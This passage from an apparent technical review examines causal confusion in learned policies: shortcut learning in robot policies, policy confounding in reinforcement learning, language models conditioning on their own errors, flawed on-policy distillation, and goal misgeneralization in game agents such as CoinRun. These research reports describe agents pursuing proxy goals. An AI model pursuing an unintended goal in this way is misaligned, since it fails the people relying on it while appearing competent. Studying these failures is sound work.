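The largest clone did best overall, and the researchers also preferred it when they watched the clones without knowing which was which. But the lap times follow depth more closely than size, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

In another experiment, more data improved prediction without clearly improving play. Yue and colleagues trained a network to infer the missing key presses in a collection of unlabeled game videos about ten times the size of their set of human recordings. They then trained a 600-million-parameter clone, first on those videos and then on the human recordings. Its held-out error was substantially lower than that of the ordinary clone of the same size, but evaluators did not significantly prefer its play. Its lap time improved from 44 to 38 seconds, but its shooter score fell from 28 to 24. Yue and colleagues suspect that the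 unrelated videos taught it movements that did not suit the game.

The main dataset also mixes passive demonstrations with corrections, in which a person took over when an earlier clone got stuck and guided it back. These corrections make up less than 1% of the data. Yue and colleagues do not report results without them, so some of the benefit they attribute to scale could come from having this data from states the clone itself reached.

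More data and larger models did not remove the confusion in one maze, where the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. Many of the recorded players pressed them while turning around, so the recordings gave little evidence that the buttons mattered. According to Yue and colleagues, a clone pressed all three in about 20% of attempts without a written instruction to press them, and in about 80% with one. The clone could already press the buttons, but it needed information about the player's purpose.

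### Shorts and ice cream

Critics of relying on scale argued in 2022 that some confusion would survive any amount of data. Suppose a model has to predict whether people buy ice cream and sees only whether they are wearing shorts. On sunny days, 90% of people in shorts buy ice cream, and on other days 25% do. The model has no information about the weather. If a share s of the shorts-wearing happens on sunny days, then

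P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9s + 0.25(1 − s)

The correct prediction is 77% in a town where s is 0.8 and 38% in a cloudier town where s is 0.2. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns will predict 57.5%, which is wrong for both. More data from the same towns makes that estimate more precise, and adding other towns only changes the average. To predict correctly in each town, the model needs the weather, or at least the name of the town, as an input.

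The mistake gets worse if the model acts. A model used to sell ice cream might suggest that people put on shorts, because shorts predict sales. But wearing shorts doesn't make anyone want ice cream, and may make them want it less by keeping them cooler. Shorts predicted sales in the recordings because people chose their clothes to suit the weather, which they no longer do if they follow the model's suggestion.

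The information a cloned policy lacks may be who took the previous action, as in the noisy-sensor case. Recordings from a thousand experts would not supply it.

This argument is compatible with Yue and colleagues' toy result. Their network's input includes the obstacle, so nothing relevant is hidden and the relation it has to learn is the same everywhere. The dispute is over how often relevant information is hidden from large models, and whether they can still learn the right relation without new kinds of data.

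### What a model can learn by reading

Defenders of scale reply that large models are trained on a great deal of text about causation. A model that has learned from this text why people buy ice cream does not have to infer the reason from the shorts they wear, and it might even predict what will happen when it starts choosing its own actions. People also learn most of their science from books instead of running the experiments.

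*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) supports part of this reply. It shows that a learner trained only on recordings can acquire strategies for finding causes and apply them once it can act, especially if the training data include explanations. But the environments were simplified, and confounding is still a challenge for passive learners. According to the paper, models with some active training will probably learn more robust strategies.

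In November 2026, Guo and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on simulated robot tasks with altered camera positions and starting poses. They chose the tasks on which π0.5, a large robot policy trained on demonstrations, had done worst. GPT-6 Astra chose target positions for the gripper, and a program turned these into motion. The model put a mug into a microwave in 94.8% of attempts. Guo and colleagues had not fine-tuned it on the task's demonstrations, so it could not learn their accidental correlations that way.

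This is a good result for general knowledge, though it does not show that reading about causality was the reason. Knowledge was also not enough for precise work, since GPT-6 Astra never managed to attach a camera to a tripod. Guo and colleagues then added each human correction to the model's next prompt, giving the positions where the operator had taken over and handed back control. Success rose to 50% on the tripod task and 99.6% on the microwave task. Each type of failure largely stopped after two or three corrections.

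### Robots that infer the wrong hidden factor

A large network may also infer a factor that the data don't record directly. If the data include sunglasses and sunscreen, it can conclude that the day is sunny and stop relying on shorts. This works when the inputs contain enough traces of the hidden factor, as in Swamy and colleagues' bandit, where payouts gradually revealed the best arm. But recordings alone may not show whether an inferred factor is the cause or just another correlate.

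Robot datasets show how such an inference can do harm. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Many such models learn from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three picked up a can of Coke instead. The spoon task comes from one laboratory's dataset, and the can task occurs only in another's.

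Each laboratory tends to record a few tasks from a few camera positions. A policy can therefore recognize the laboratory from the viewpoint and guess the task without using the instruction. This shortcut depends on correctly inferring the hidden factor, which here is the source of the recording.

Xing and colleagues describe this with two variables, the task u and an irrelevant factor v such as the viewpoint. Suppose the data consist of two equally large parts that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and that task and viewpoint are independent within each part. Then the normalized mutual information between them is

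4/(C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of task and viewpoint within both parts, in bits. If each part has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each part, C is 8 and the result is 1/3. The viewpoint still reveals which part a recording comes from, but that now leaves four possible tasks. Recording each scene a hundred times more often would not change C at all.

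If the two parts share tasks or viewpoints, the correlation can weaken further. Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm by fine-tuning π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on one task recorded from one camera position and a second task recorded from another. When they swapped the camera positions, the policy succeeded in only 20% of attempts, often carrying out the task recorded from that viewpoint regardless of the instruction. Adding recordings of a third object from both positions eliminated the shortcut and raised success to 75%. Generating artificial images of the existing recordings from the other viewpoint instead raised it to 55%.

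More variety can also make the confusion worse. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because every viewpoint identified a single task. They note that the developers of π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics have largely avoided Open X-Embodiment in favor of more carefully controlled data.

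These experiments suggest that a large model trained on data of this kind will keep accidental correlations. The link between viewpoint and task is simple and holds in every recording, so nothing in training pushes the model to discard it unless some recordings break it. This counts against a common defense of scale, that accidental correlations are shallow patterns which a large model will discard as it finds more compact explanations.

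The viewpoint is a wrong input in de Haan and colleagues' sense, but the policy's own movements do not move a fixed camera. The failure appears when someone rearranges the scene, so it does not involve the feedback that makes a cloned policy keep repeating its own past actions.

### How far newer policies have come

Robot policies' success rates under changed conditions have risen quickly. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests policies in simulation after changing the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of objects. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, succeeded in 15.6% of these tests and in 0.8% of those with a moved camera. OpenVLA-OFT, a version with improved fine-tuning, reached 69.6% overall and 56.4% with a moved camera. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 98.2% in the original scenes and 87.8%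 overall in the changed ones, but only 60.9% with a moved camera.

Size does not explain all of this progress. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes a gap in robustness to how a policy receives the signal from its vision-language model, not to that model itself. The paper's policy ranked fourth of fourteen overall but succeeded in only 9.8% of tests with a moved camera.

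A policy needs to know where the camera is to judge distances, so not every failure in these tests is causal confusion. A high score can also be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 79.5% of tests with reworded instructions, but rewording would not affect a policy that ignored the instruction. Guo and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that these models are largely insensitive to changes in language.

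Look-alike objects cause similar failures in smaller policies. In *What Matters, When?*, a policy that moved an object into a container succeeded in 99.7% of clean scenes and 14.0% of scenes with similar objects and containers added. Pasting artificial competitors into the images from the same demonstrations made appearance a less reliable guide, and training on the edited images raised the success rate in the scenes with added objects to 64.0%.

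### Better results from fewer demonstrations

If the balance of the data matters more than the amount, removing demonstrations should sometimes help. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CUPID* with a robot that pulls a book from a shelf. The robot should pull horizontally if nothing lies on the target book and vertically if another book is stacked on top. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of each movement, but horizontal pulls occurred more often in front of a white background. There, the policy often pulled horizontally even when a book was stacked on top, and the stacked book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of attempts.

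CUPID decides which demonstrations to remove by estimating how each one affects success. It uses *influence functions*, which approximate how a trained network's output would change if one training example counted slightly more. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the policy and mark each run with R = 1 for success or R = −1 for failure.
2. For every action in a run, estimate how much each recorded step in a demonstration made that action more likely.
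3. Add up these influences for the demonstration, multiply by R and divide by the length of the run.
4. Average over the runs, and remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals.

A demonstration scores badly if it encouraged the actions taken in failed runs. On the bookshelf task, CUPID removed mainly horizontal pulls in front of the white background. After Agia and colleagues removed half the demonstrations and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 84% of attempts. Each rate comes from 25 attempts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap of 40 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

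Another method tested, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones. The classifier appeared to learn a spurious correlation of its own, associating failure with the stacked book, which was present when the policy failed, instead of the background that had triggered the wrong movement. Methods that ranked demonstrations by quality barely helped, because the horizontal pulls were smooth and consistent.

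Agia and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on data from two other tasks, and it did better with the demonstrations CUPID selected. They conclude that more pretraining alone does not enable such a model to ignore poor or brittle strategies in its fine-tuning data. But CUPID requires runs of the policy, so its success is not evidence that recordings alone are enough. It also cannot supply cases that no demonstration contains.

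### A correction network that sees the action it corrects

The remaining reply to the critics is that a large model can be wrong at first and improve through further training in the setting where it is used. Further training on a fixed loss may only replace old correlations with new ones, but corrections of the model's own mistakes contain information that the original recordings lack. Guo and colleagues' small correction network learns from such corrections. Their theorem concerns an input that they say makes this learning fail, however much data there is.

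Let a_b be the large policy's intended action, a_h the operator's action and x the camera images and robot state. The small network Δ learns to predict the difference a_h − a_b. If it receives a_b as an input, its error on each example is

Δ(a_b, x) − (a_h − a_b) = [a_b + Δ(a_b, x)] − a_h

The expression in square brackets, f(a_b, x), is the action the robot would carry out. The right-hand side is the error of a policy f that clones the operator directly. Each Δ corresponds to exactly one f and vice versa, because a network that receives a_b can always subtract it from f to recover Δ. The two problems therefore have the same solutions with the same errors, for any dataset and any loss that depends only on this error.

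The algebra is correct, but it describes two ways of writing the same set of policies. The proof involves no confounder, no intervention and no difference between training and deployment. Guo and colleagues write that no amount of data removes the shortcut. That is true of the equivalence but not of the failure, because with unlimited data the best f predicts the operator's action as well as those inputs allow, and cloning the operator well would be a success. In the noisy hazard example, by contrast, the copying clone fails even with unlimited data.

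"Cloning from scratch" also overstates the difficulty. The cloned policy f receives the large policy's action, so it can start by repeating that action and change it only where necessary. The theorem allows f to be any function and does not account for which function a small network will learn first. Guo and colleagues also penalize large corrections during training. This penalty pulls f's output toward the large policy's action, which plain cloning does not do, so the theorem does not strictly cover their training method.

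The equivalence can hold even for the recommended design. If the images and state that the small network sees fully determine the large policy's action, a_b, a flexible enough network could compute a_b itself and subtract it, so removing a_b from the inputs would in principle change nothing. In practice, a small network cannot reproduce a large one, and π0.5's action may also depend on random noise or earlier images. The benefit of removing a_b therefore probably comes from what a small network can learn from a few takeovers.

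Causal confusion may still have played a part. Operators take over only when the large policy is going wrong, so the small network receives a_b mostly in situations where that action needs correcting. It could learn to change certain intended actions even when they are right. In the simulated test with soft pads, the robot that received this input often hovered over the target, moving slightly back and forth until time ran out. Its success rate was lower than without any correction, but its average coverage of the target was higher, at 50.9% compared with 39.3%. These results fit either a badly learned policy or a misleading input. Training the same network on many more takeovers would help distinguish them, since a shortage of data should then matter less.

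The practical method works on a real robot. Guo and colleagues trained π0.5 on five hours of demonstrations of inserting three types of plug into a power strip, then compared three ways of using two more hours of human work.

| Method | Successful insertions |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 10.0% |
| Correction network trained during use | 53.3% |
| Takeovers added to the demonstrations, π0.5 retrained | 20.0% |
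| Reinforcement learning on the robot, starting from new demonstrations | 3.3% |

Each method had ten attempts with each type of plug, and the number of successes rose from 3 in 30 (10.0%) to 16 in 30 (53.3%). The same takeovers helped much less when Guo and colleagues mixed them into the original training data. On this task, they did not test a correction network that received the intended action as input, so the result supports learning from corrections during use, but not their causal explanation of why that input does harm.

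## Whether training on the learner's own behavior removes the confusion

The second and third views both recommend training the learner in situations it brings about itself. DAgger does this with an expert's labels. Reinforcement learning does it without an expert, by having the agent act, receive a numerical reward and adjust its policy to earn more. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that practice in its own states does not always prevent such an agent from becoming causally confused, because its own policy can create the misleading correlation during training. They call this *policy confounding*.

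### The Frozen T-Maze

In the main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of the same color at the far end. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong goal, and −0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the color.

With practice, the agent settles on one route for each signal, the upper route for green and the lower one for purple. From then on, its location reveals the signal, so a network can ignore the signal after the first move without losing reward.

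To test the agents, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushes agents from the upper route to the lower one and vice versa. An agent that remembers the signal can still reach the right goal. They trained the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method that learns only from runs of the current policy. Reward in the icy maze rose at first and then fell as the agents committed to their routes, while reward in the ordinary maze stayed high.

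To check whether the agents had stopped using the signal, they also changed the remembered signal from green to purple, left the rest of the agent's memory alone, and measured how much its action probabilities shifted. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a clear effect in the upper right corner of the maze. After 100,000 steps, it had no effect there, and the signal mattered only at the start. The agent had learned to use the right cause, but further training on its own runs made it stop doing so.

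### How the policy creates the correlation

Let s be everything the agent has observed so far, and Φ(s) the part of it that the network uses. Φ is *Markov* if, for every state and action, Φ(s) predicts the reward and what comes next as well as s does. In the maze, Φ(s) must include both the signal and the current location to meet this condition. Φ is *π-Markov* if the condition holds for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there; it need not hold elsewhere. Once the agent follows fixed routes, location alone is π-Markov after the first move.

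Suau and colleagues say that a policy confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

where R^π is the reward under π, or if the prediction of the next Φ differs in the same way. Setting Φ(s) from outside brings in every state with those values, including states the policy never visits. An agent that reaches the green goal by itself earns +1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone places it there, the reward may be +1 or −1.

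The signal always determines which goal is right. If the agent moves at random, the signal has no effect on its location. A trained policy makes the first move depend on the signal, so the signal becomes a common cause of the agent's location and the right goal. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a π-Markov representation leaves out a variable that a Markov one needs, the policy confounds that representation. The network can also come to rely on a useless variable. If an agent always walks the same route at the same pace, for example, it can infer its location from a clock. Suau and colleagues offer this as the explanation for earlier reports of game-playing agents that relied on timers and background clouds.

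The clone's driving in the brake-light example breaks a correlation that held in the expert's data, but the agent's behavior in the maze preserves the correlation, so more of that behavior cannot expose the fault. Even rare accidents would do little to correct it. If something moved the agent onto the wrong route in 1% of episodes, ignoring the signal would change the reward in those episodes from +1 to −1. This would lower the average reward by 0.02 per episode, a fifth of the penalty for one extra step.

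### Older and more varied experience

The agents did better when they also trained on older runs. DQN (deep Q-network) stores past steps in a *replay buffer* and trains on samples from it. DQN agents did well in both the ordinary and the icy maze when the buffer held 100,000 steps, but their reward on the ice fell when it held only 10,000. Their random exploration ended after 20,000 steps, so the small buffer contained none of it from step 30,000 on, and the large buffer would eventually lose it too.

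DQN is off-policy, so this result seems to contradict the second and third views. But its old data came from its own earlier policies, whereas a clone's data come from an expert. DAgger also keeps the data from every round, which should give it some of the same protection.

When Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones, its performance on the ice no longer declined. The same change failed in a second task, Key2Door, where the agent must fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training the agent starts near the key, so it normally has the key by the time it reaches the door. In the test it starts near the door and tries to open it without the key. Random actions in training probably bring it to the door without the key too rarely to prevent this mistake. All the tasks were small grids designed to bring out the problem, and Suau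 and colleagues leave open how common it is in realistic settings.

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that a common ingredient of reinforcement learning can also reduce the problem. Many methods make an action more likely in proportion to a score. The score can be Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s, or the *advantage*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

where V(Φ(s)) is the average of Q over all the states that look the same to the network and the actions the agent takes in them. Separating the current pair (s, a) from that average gives

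A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

Here P is the share of those visits in which the agent is in state s and takes action a, and Q̃ is the average over the remaining pairs. More routine pairs have smaller scores. The table shows this for an agent that moves toward the door in Key2Door and whose network uses only the agent's location.

| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key at the door | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
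|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-values are 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row. Training on Q-values therefore keeps strengthening the habit of moving toward the door, while training on the advantage almost stops strengthening that habit once it is routine. PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the altered versions of all three test tasks, while those trained on Q-values did badly.

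The PPO agents in the earlier study also used advantages. Suau attributes their failure to a step in most PPO implementations that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which makes the small ones large again. In Key2Door, agents succeeded at the altered task only without this step.

Training on advantages cannot make up for missing experience, though. In the last row, the agent reaches the door without the key at most about once in a thousand visits, and a batch with no such visit contains no large negative score. Smaller updates may only preserve what the network learned earlier. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on advantages also kept using several routes, so their data stayed more varied. Suau says that the advantage does not guarantee a causal representation.

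### Language models that see their own mistakes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Much of its training uses text that people wrote, so that training resembles behavioral cloning. Mistakes add up in long tasks even if they do not affect one another. To show that earlier mistakes cause later ones, an experiment therefore has to change the earlier mistakes and hold the rest of the task fixed.

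Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a simple adding task. The model received a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its last total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation grew longer.

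They then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The model lost some accuracy even with no errors in the history, which is an effect of length. It lost more as the share of errors rose, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Because the edit is an intervention, and earlier mistakes have no bearing on how to add the next number, this further loss is evidence of causal confusion as well as accumulating error.

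Their explanation is that models learn to produce likely text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. This could be a case of the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. Suppose 90% of texts come from careful writers, who get 1% of sums wrong, and 10% come from careless writers, who get 30% wrong. A perfect predictor gives the first sum a 3.9% probability of being wrong. After one error, the odds that the writer is careless are 10 to 3, and the probability that the next sum is wrong rises to 23%. A model that treats its own error as evidence about the writer therefore becomes six times as likely to make another, even though its ability to add has not changed. The experiment fits this account but does not test it, because it does not show what the models infer about the writer.

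Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, got worse as errors increased. But Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at tasks instead of continuing text. Another is that the history omitted their earlier reasoning, so they worked out each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also helped models that did not reason, which supports the second explanation, but deletion works only because the task requires nothing older than the last total.

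Reasoning does not always help so much. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems with wrong draft solutions and told the models to check the drafts. On selected problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 65.0% to 41.3% for Qwen3-32B. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%. Even when told that the draft was wrong, the models were generally less accurate than without it. In an arithmetic puzzle, solutions the models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were also closer to it in structure than solutions they wrote without it.

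These drafts came from a fixed set of open models, so the drop can occur without a model misreading its own actions. In another test, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined as it repeatedly revised its own answers, whereas taking a majority vote among independent answers improved accuracy.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured how much the record of past failures itself lowers the success of agents that act through text commands. In a simulated household, the model Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of tasks when its history contained no failed commands, and 6.7% when failed commands and their error messages made up at least 40% of the history. Because difficult tasks could cause both the failed commands and the low success, Wang, An and colleagues also restarted runs from the same point, with the same number of actions left, and inserted either failed commands or neutral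 text of the same length. The failed commands lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the neutral text did, so the failure text does cause harm, but far less in these tests than the raw gap of 33.4 points suggests.

Wang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning on their own runs, but the models did not learn to avoid failed commands until the training signal took account of them. When the reward depended only on final success, the share of failure text in the history rose in all six combinations of model and task. For Qwen3-8B on the household task, it rose from 6.7% to 8.7%. Adding a separate signal for the share of commands that could be carried out reduced it to 2.8%, and the success rate rose from 31.2% to 41.2%.

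### Teachers that grade the student's own text

*On-policy distillation* is the closest counterpart of DAgger for language models. A student model writes an answer, and at each token a teacher model gives its own probabilities for what should come next. The student then moves toward the teacher by minimizing, for example,

E[Σ KL(p_S(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_T(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))]

where x is the problem, y is the student's own answer, and p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the method to DAgger and point out that DAgger's better guarantee requires an expert who can recover from the learner's mistakes.

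A language-model teacher may not be able to guide a student reliably on the student's own text, because the teacher has to continue text that it would not have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) treats this as a second mismatch, in addition to the familiar one in which a student trains on the teacher's text and then has to continue its own. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested teachers by having them finish answers that students had begun. When the student's answer was wrong, the teacher's accuracy dropped markedly as it received more of that answer. According to *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), the teacher's probabilities then split between continuing the wrong path and turning back.

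A learner can therefore visit the right states in training and still get poor labels. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 904 problems that it often or always got wrong. Accuracy on 30 competition problems fell in all five matched versions, even though the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's during training. These five declines are weak evidence, and three repeats of one version changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also report eight declines out of eight, but that count includes a run with no teacher and one that imitated reference solutions directly.

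The same procedure raised a smaller student's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 easier problems. The two tests differ in the student and the difficulty of the problems, so they do not prove that wrong student text caused the decline. If it did, the teacher's guidance was at fault, and the student did not necessarily confuse any causes. Two remedies are based on this explanation. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) first trains the teacher to correctly finish answers that the student started, and *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses only the early part of a failed answer.

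Some versions bring back the third view's problem of hidden information. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher is given the reference solution. *DOPD* (2026) tested this kind of gap by giving extra information to the teacher, the student or both. When only one of them had it, performance improved slightly at first and later declined, and the student's output became much less varied. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, call this narrowing the dominant failure of self-distillation, though other training methods cause it too. They also warn that scores on a 30-question competition can differ by 15 points between two random seeds.

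Ortega and colleagues prove only that the learner will match the informed expert's average behavior, which does not rule out this failure. An expert who knows which box holds the prize never needs to look inside first, so a learner who copies that expert will not learn to look. Likewise, a teacher that has seen the solution has little reason to explore or check its work.

On-policy text is not always necessary either. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) combined the skills of several teachers in one student, and well-tuned training on the teachers' own text worked about as well as on-policy distillation. This fits the newer theory of cloning, in which enough demonstrations may suffice if the learner can represent the expert.

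### What the learner's own data can correct

On-policy data can correct a false correlation if the learner's behavior breaks it, as the copying clone's behavior does in the hazard example. In the Frozen T-Maze, however, the habit never leads to a mistake during training, just as the compass did no harm in the ant mazes until the wind changed.

DAgger's guarantee has the same limit, since it bounds the learner's cost only under its training conditions, which may include few of the states an outside disturbance could produce. As a reinforcement learner converges, it also visits fewer kinds of states, so more accidental correlations hold without exception in its recent data. Low error in its own states is then weak evidence that it relies on the right causes. A better test is to move the agent somewhere it would not have gone, or to change one remembered input, as Suau and colleagues did.

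Suau and colleagues give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee through a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee and comes back with copies. If it keeps training after that, its own runs will include trips through the printer room to the coffee machine, which can correct the habit. But the robot has to make the mistake first, and if the corridor reopens, later training may bring the habit back.

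## How causal confusion bears on goal misgeneralization

In *goal misgeneralization*, a trained agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. For example, an agent that slips on the ice onto the other route in the Frozen T-Maze may walk straight to the wrong goal. This differs from the failure of a car that has learned to use its own brake as a cue, which doesn't move at all.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by comparing two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. On one explanation the path comes from pursuing some reward R, and on the other it comes from a *device*, a fixed rule d that maps observations to actions without any goal. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

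p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

where η is the prior probability of each reward or rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in a changed environment and p_agent is nonetheless larger than p_device on average. Langosco and colleagues tried this on artificial paths through a small grid. After they moved the goal, paths that still led to its old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, while paths that mostly wandered at random had a probability of 6.7%. They concede that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

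*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further tuning would make it do the task well. This definition covers any learning system, whether or not it represents a goal internally.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always stood at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

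The goals "reach the end wall" and "move right" would both explain this behavior, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy had therefore learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

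In a maze game, an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where the red line blocked the way.

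The third game has keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

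Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and it must contain a *proxy*, a substitute goal that correlates with the intended reward only in training. An agent is more likely to learn the proxy when the proxy involves simpler features or provides more frequent feedback, much as copying the previous action is easier to learn than driving.

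### Agents that change their own situation

The experimenters moved the coin and the cheese, but Shah and colleagues also describe agents that cause the distribution shift themselves. In one grid world, an agent gets +1 for collecting an apple and -1 for colliding with a monster, and a shield destroys the next monster that hits it. They trained an agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and then let it run for 200 steps. The agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields instead of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

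In another grid world, the agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. It learned continuously, with no separate test phase. At first it was so clumsy that any improvement in chopping increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it cut down all the trees in most of its environments, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. This policy-induced shift came from the agent's growing skill, whereas a cloned policy drifts because of its errors.

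A third agent, trained by reinforcement learning, had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that knew the order. Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing reward, even though its observations included those losses. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. Competently following the wrong expert was worse than getting stuck, because an idle or random agent would usually have scored 0 or 1.

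Goal misgeneralization can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted the language model Gopher with ten examples of evaluating expressions with exactly two unknowns. In each example, the model asks the user for both values. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was.

### Whether one is a case of the other

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, treat goal misgeneralization as one possible result of causal confusion. On their account, the CoinRun agent confuses running to the right with getting the coin. The two failures do have the same root. The driver's recordings fit both "brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on" at nearly every frame, and the training levels fit both "get the coin" and "go right". But the standard examples differ in three ways:

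| | Latched car | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it gets wrong | What causes the expert's action | What causes the reward |
| How it behaves afterwards | Repeats one action | Avoids obstacles and finishes the level |
| What breaks the correlation | Its own driving | Experimenters moving the coin |

Only the first row comes close to separating causal confusion from goal misgeneralization in general. Whether the learner causes the shift itself does not separate them, since the agent with the shields broke the correlation by itself, while the compass in the ant mazes misled clones only after the experimenters changed the wind. Competence does not separate them either, since Gupta and colleagues' causally confused maze agents behaved almost exactly like the agent in the cheese experiment.

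The latched car, however, is not a case of goal misgeneralization. The rule "repeat the last action" explains its path perfectly, so there is no reason to attribute a goal to the car. Keeping the brake on would not qualify as a misgeneralized goal under Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires a non-trivial task that the system performs nearly as well as possible.

Goal misgeneralization can also occur without causal confusion in the strict sense. Keys do cause reward, since no chest opens without one, and shields do prevent losses while monsters are around. These agents kept pursuing a real cause in situations where it no longer helped, rather than mistaking a correlate for a cause. Masking the keys would only have prevented them from planning how to open chests. The two categories therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. Causal confusion describes what a policy relies on,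 while goal misgeneralization describes how a failed agent behaves.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

All the game-playing agents above received the correct reward in training. For many tasks nobody can write the reward down, so developers show people pairs of runs, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* on the answers. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers run B to run A is

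exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the total reward that the model gives to a run. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to earn as much of this learned reward as possible.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They generated runs by adding different amounts of noise to an expert's actions, then used the known true reward to label 52,326 pairs of these runs. The reward model's inputs contained everything needed to work out the true reward. They then compared policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one.

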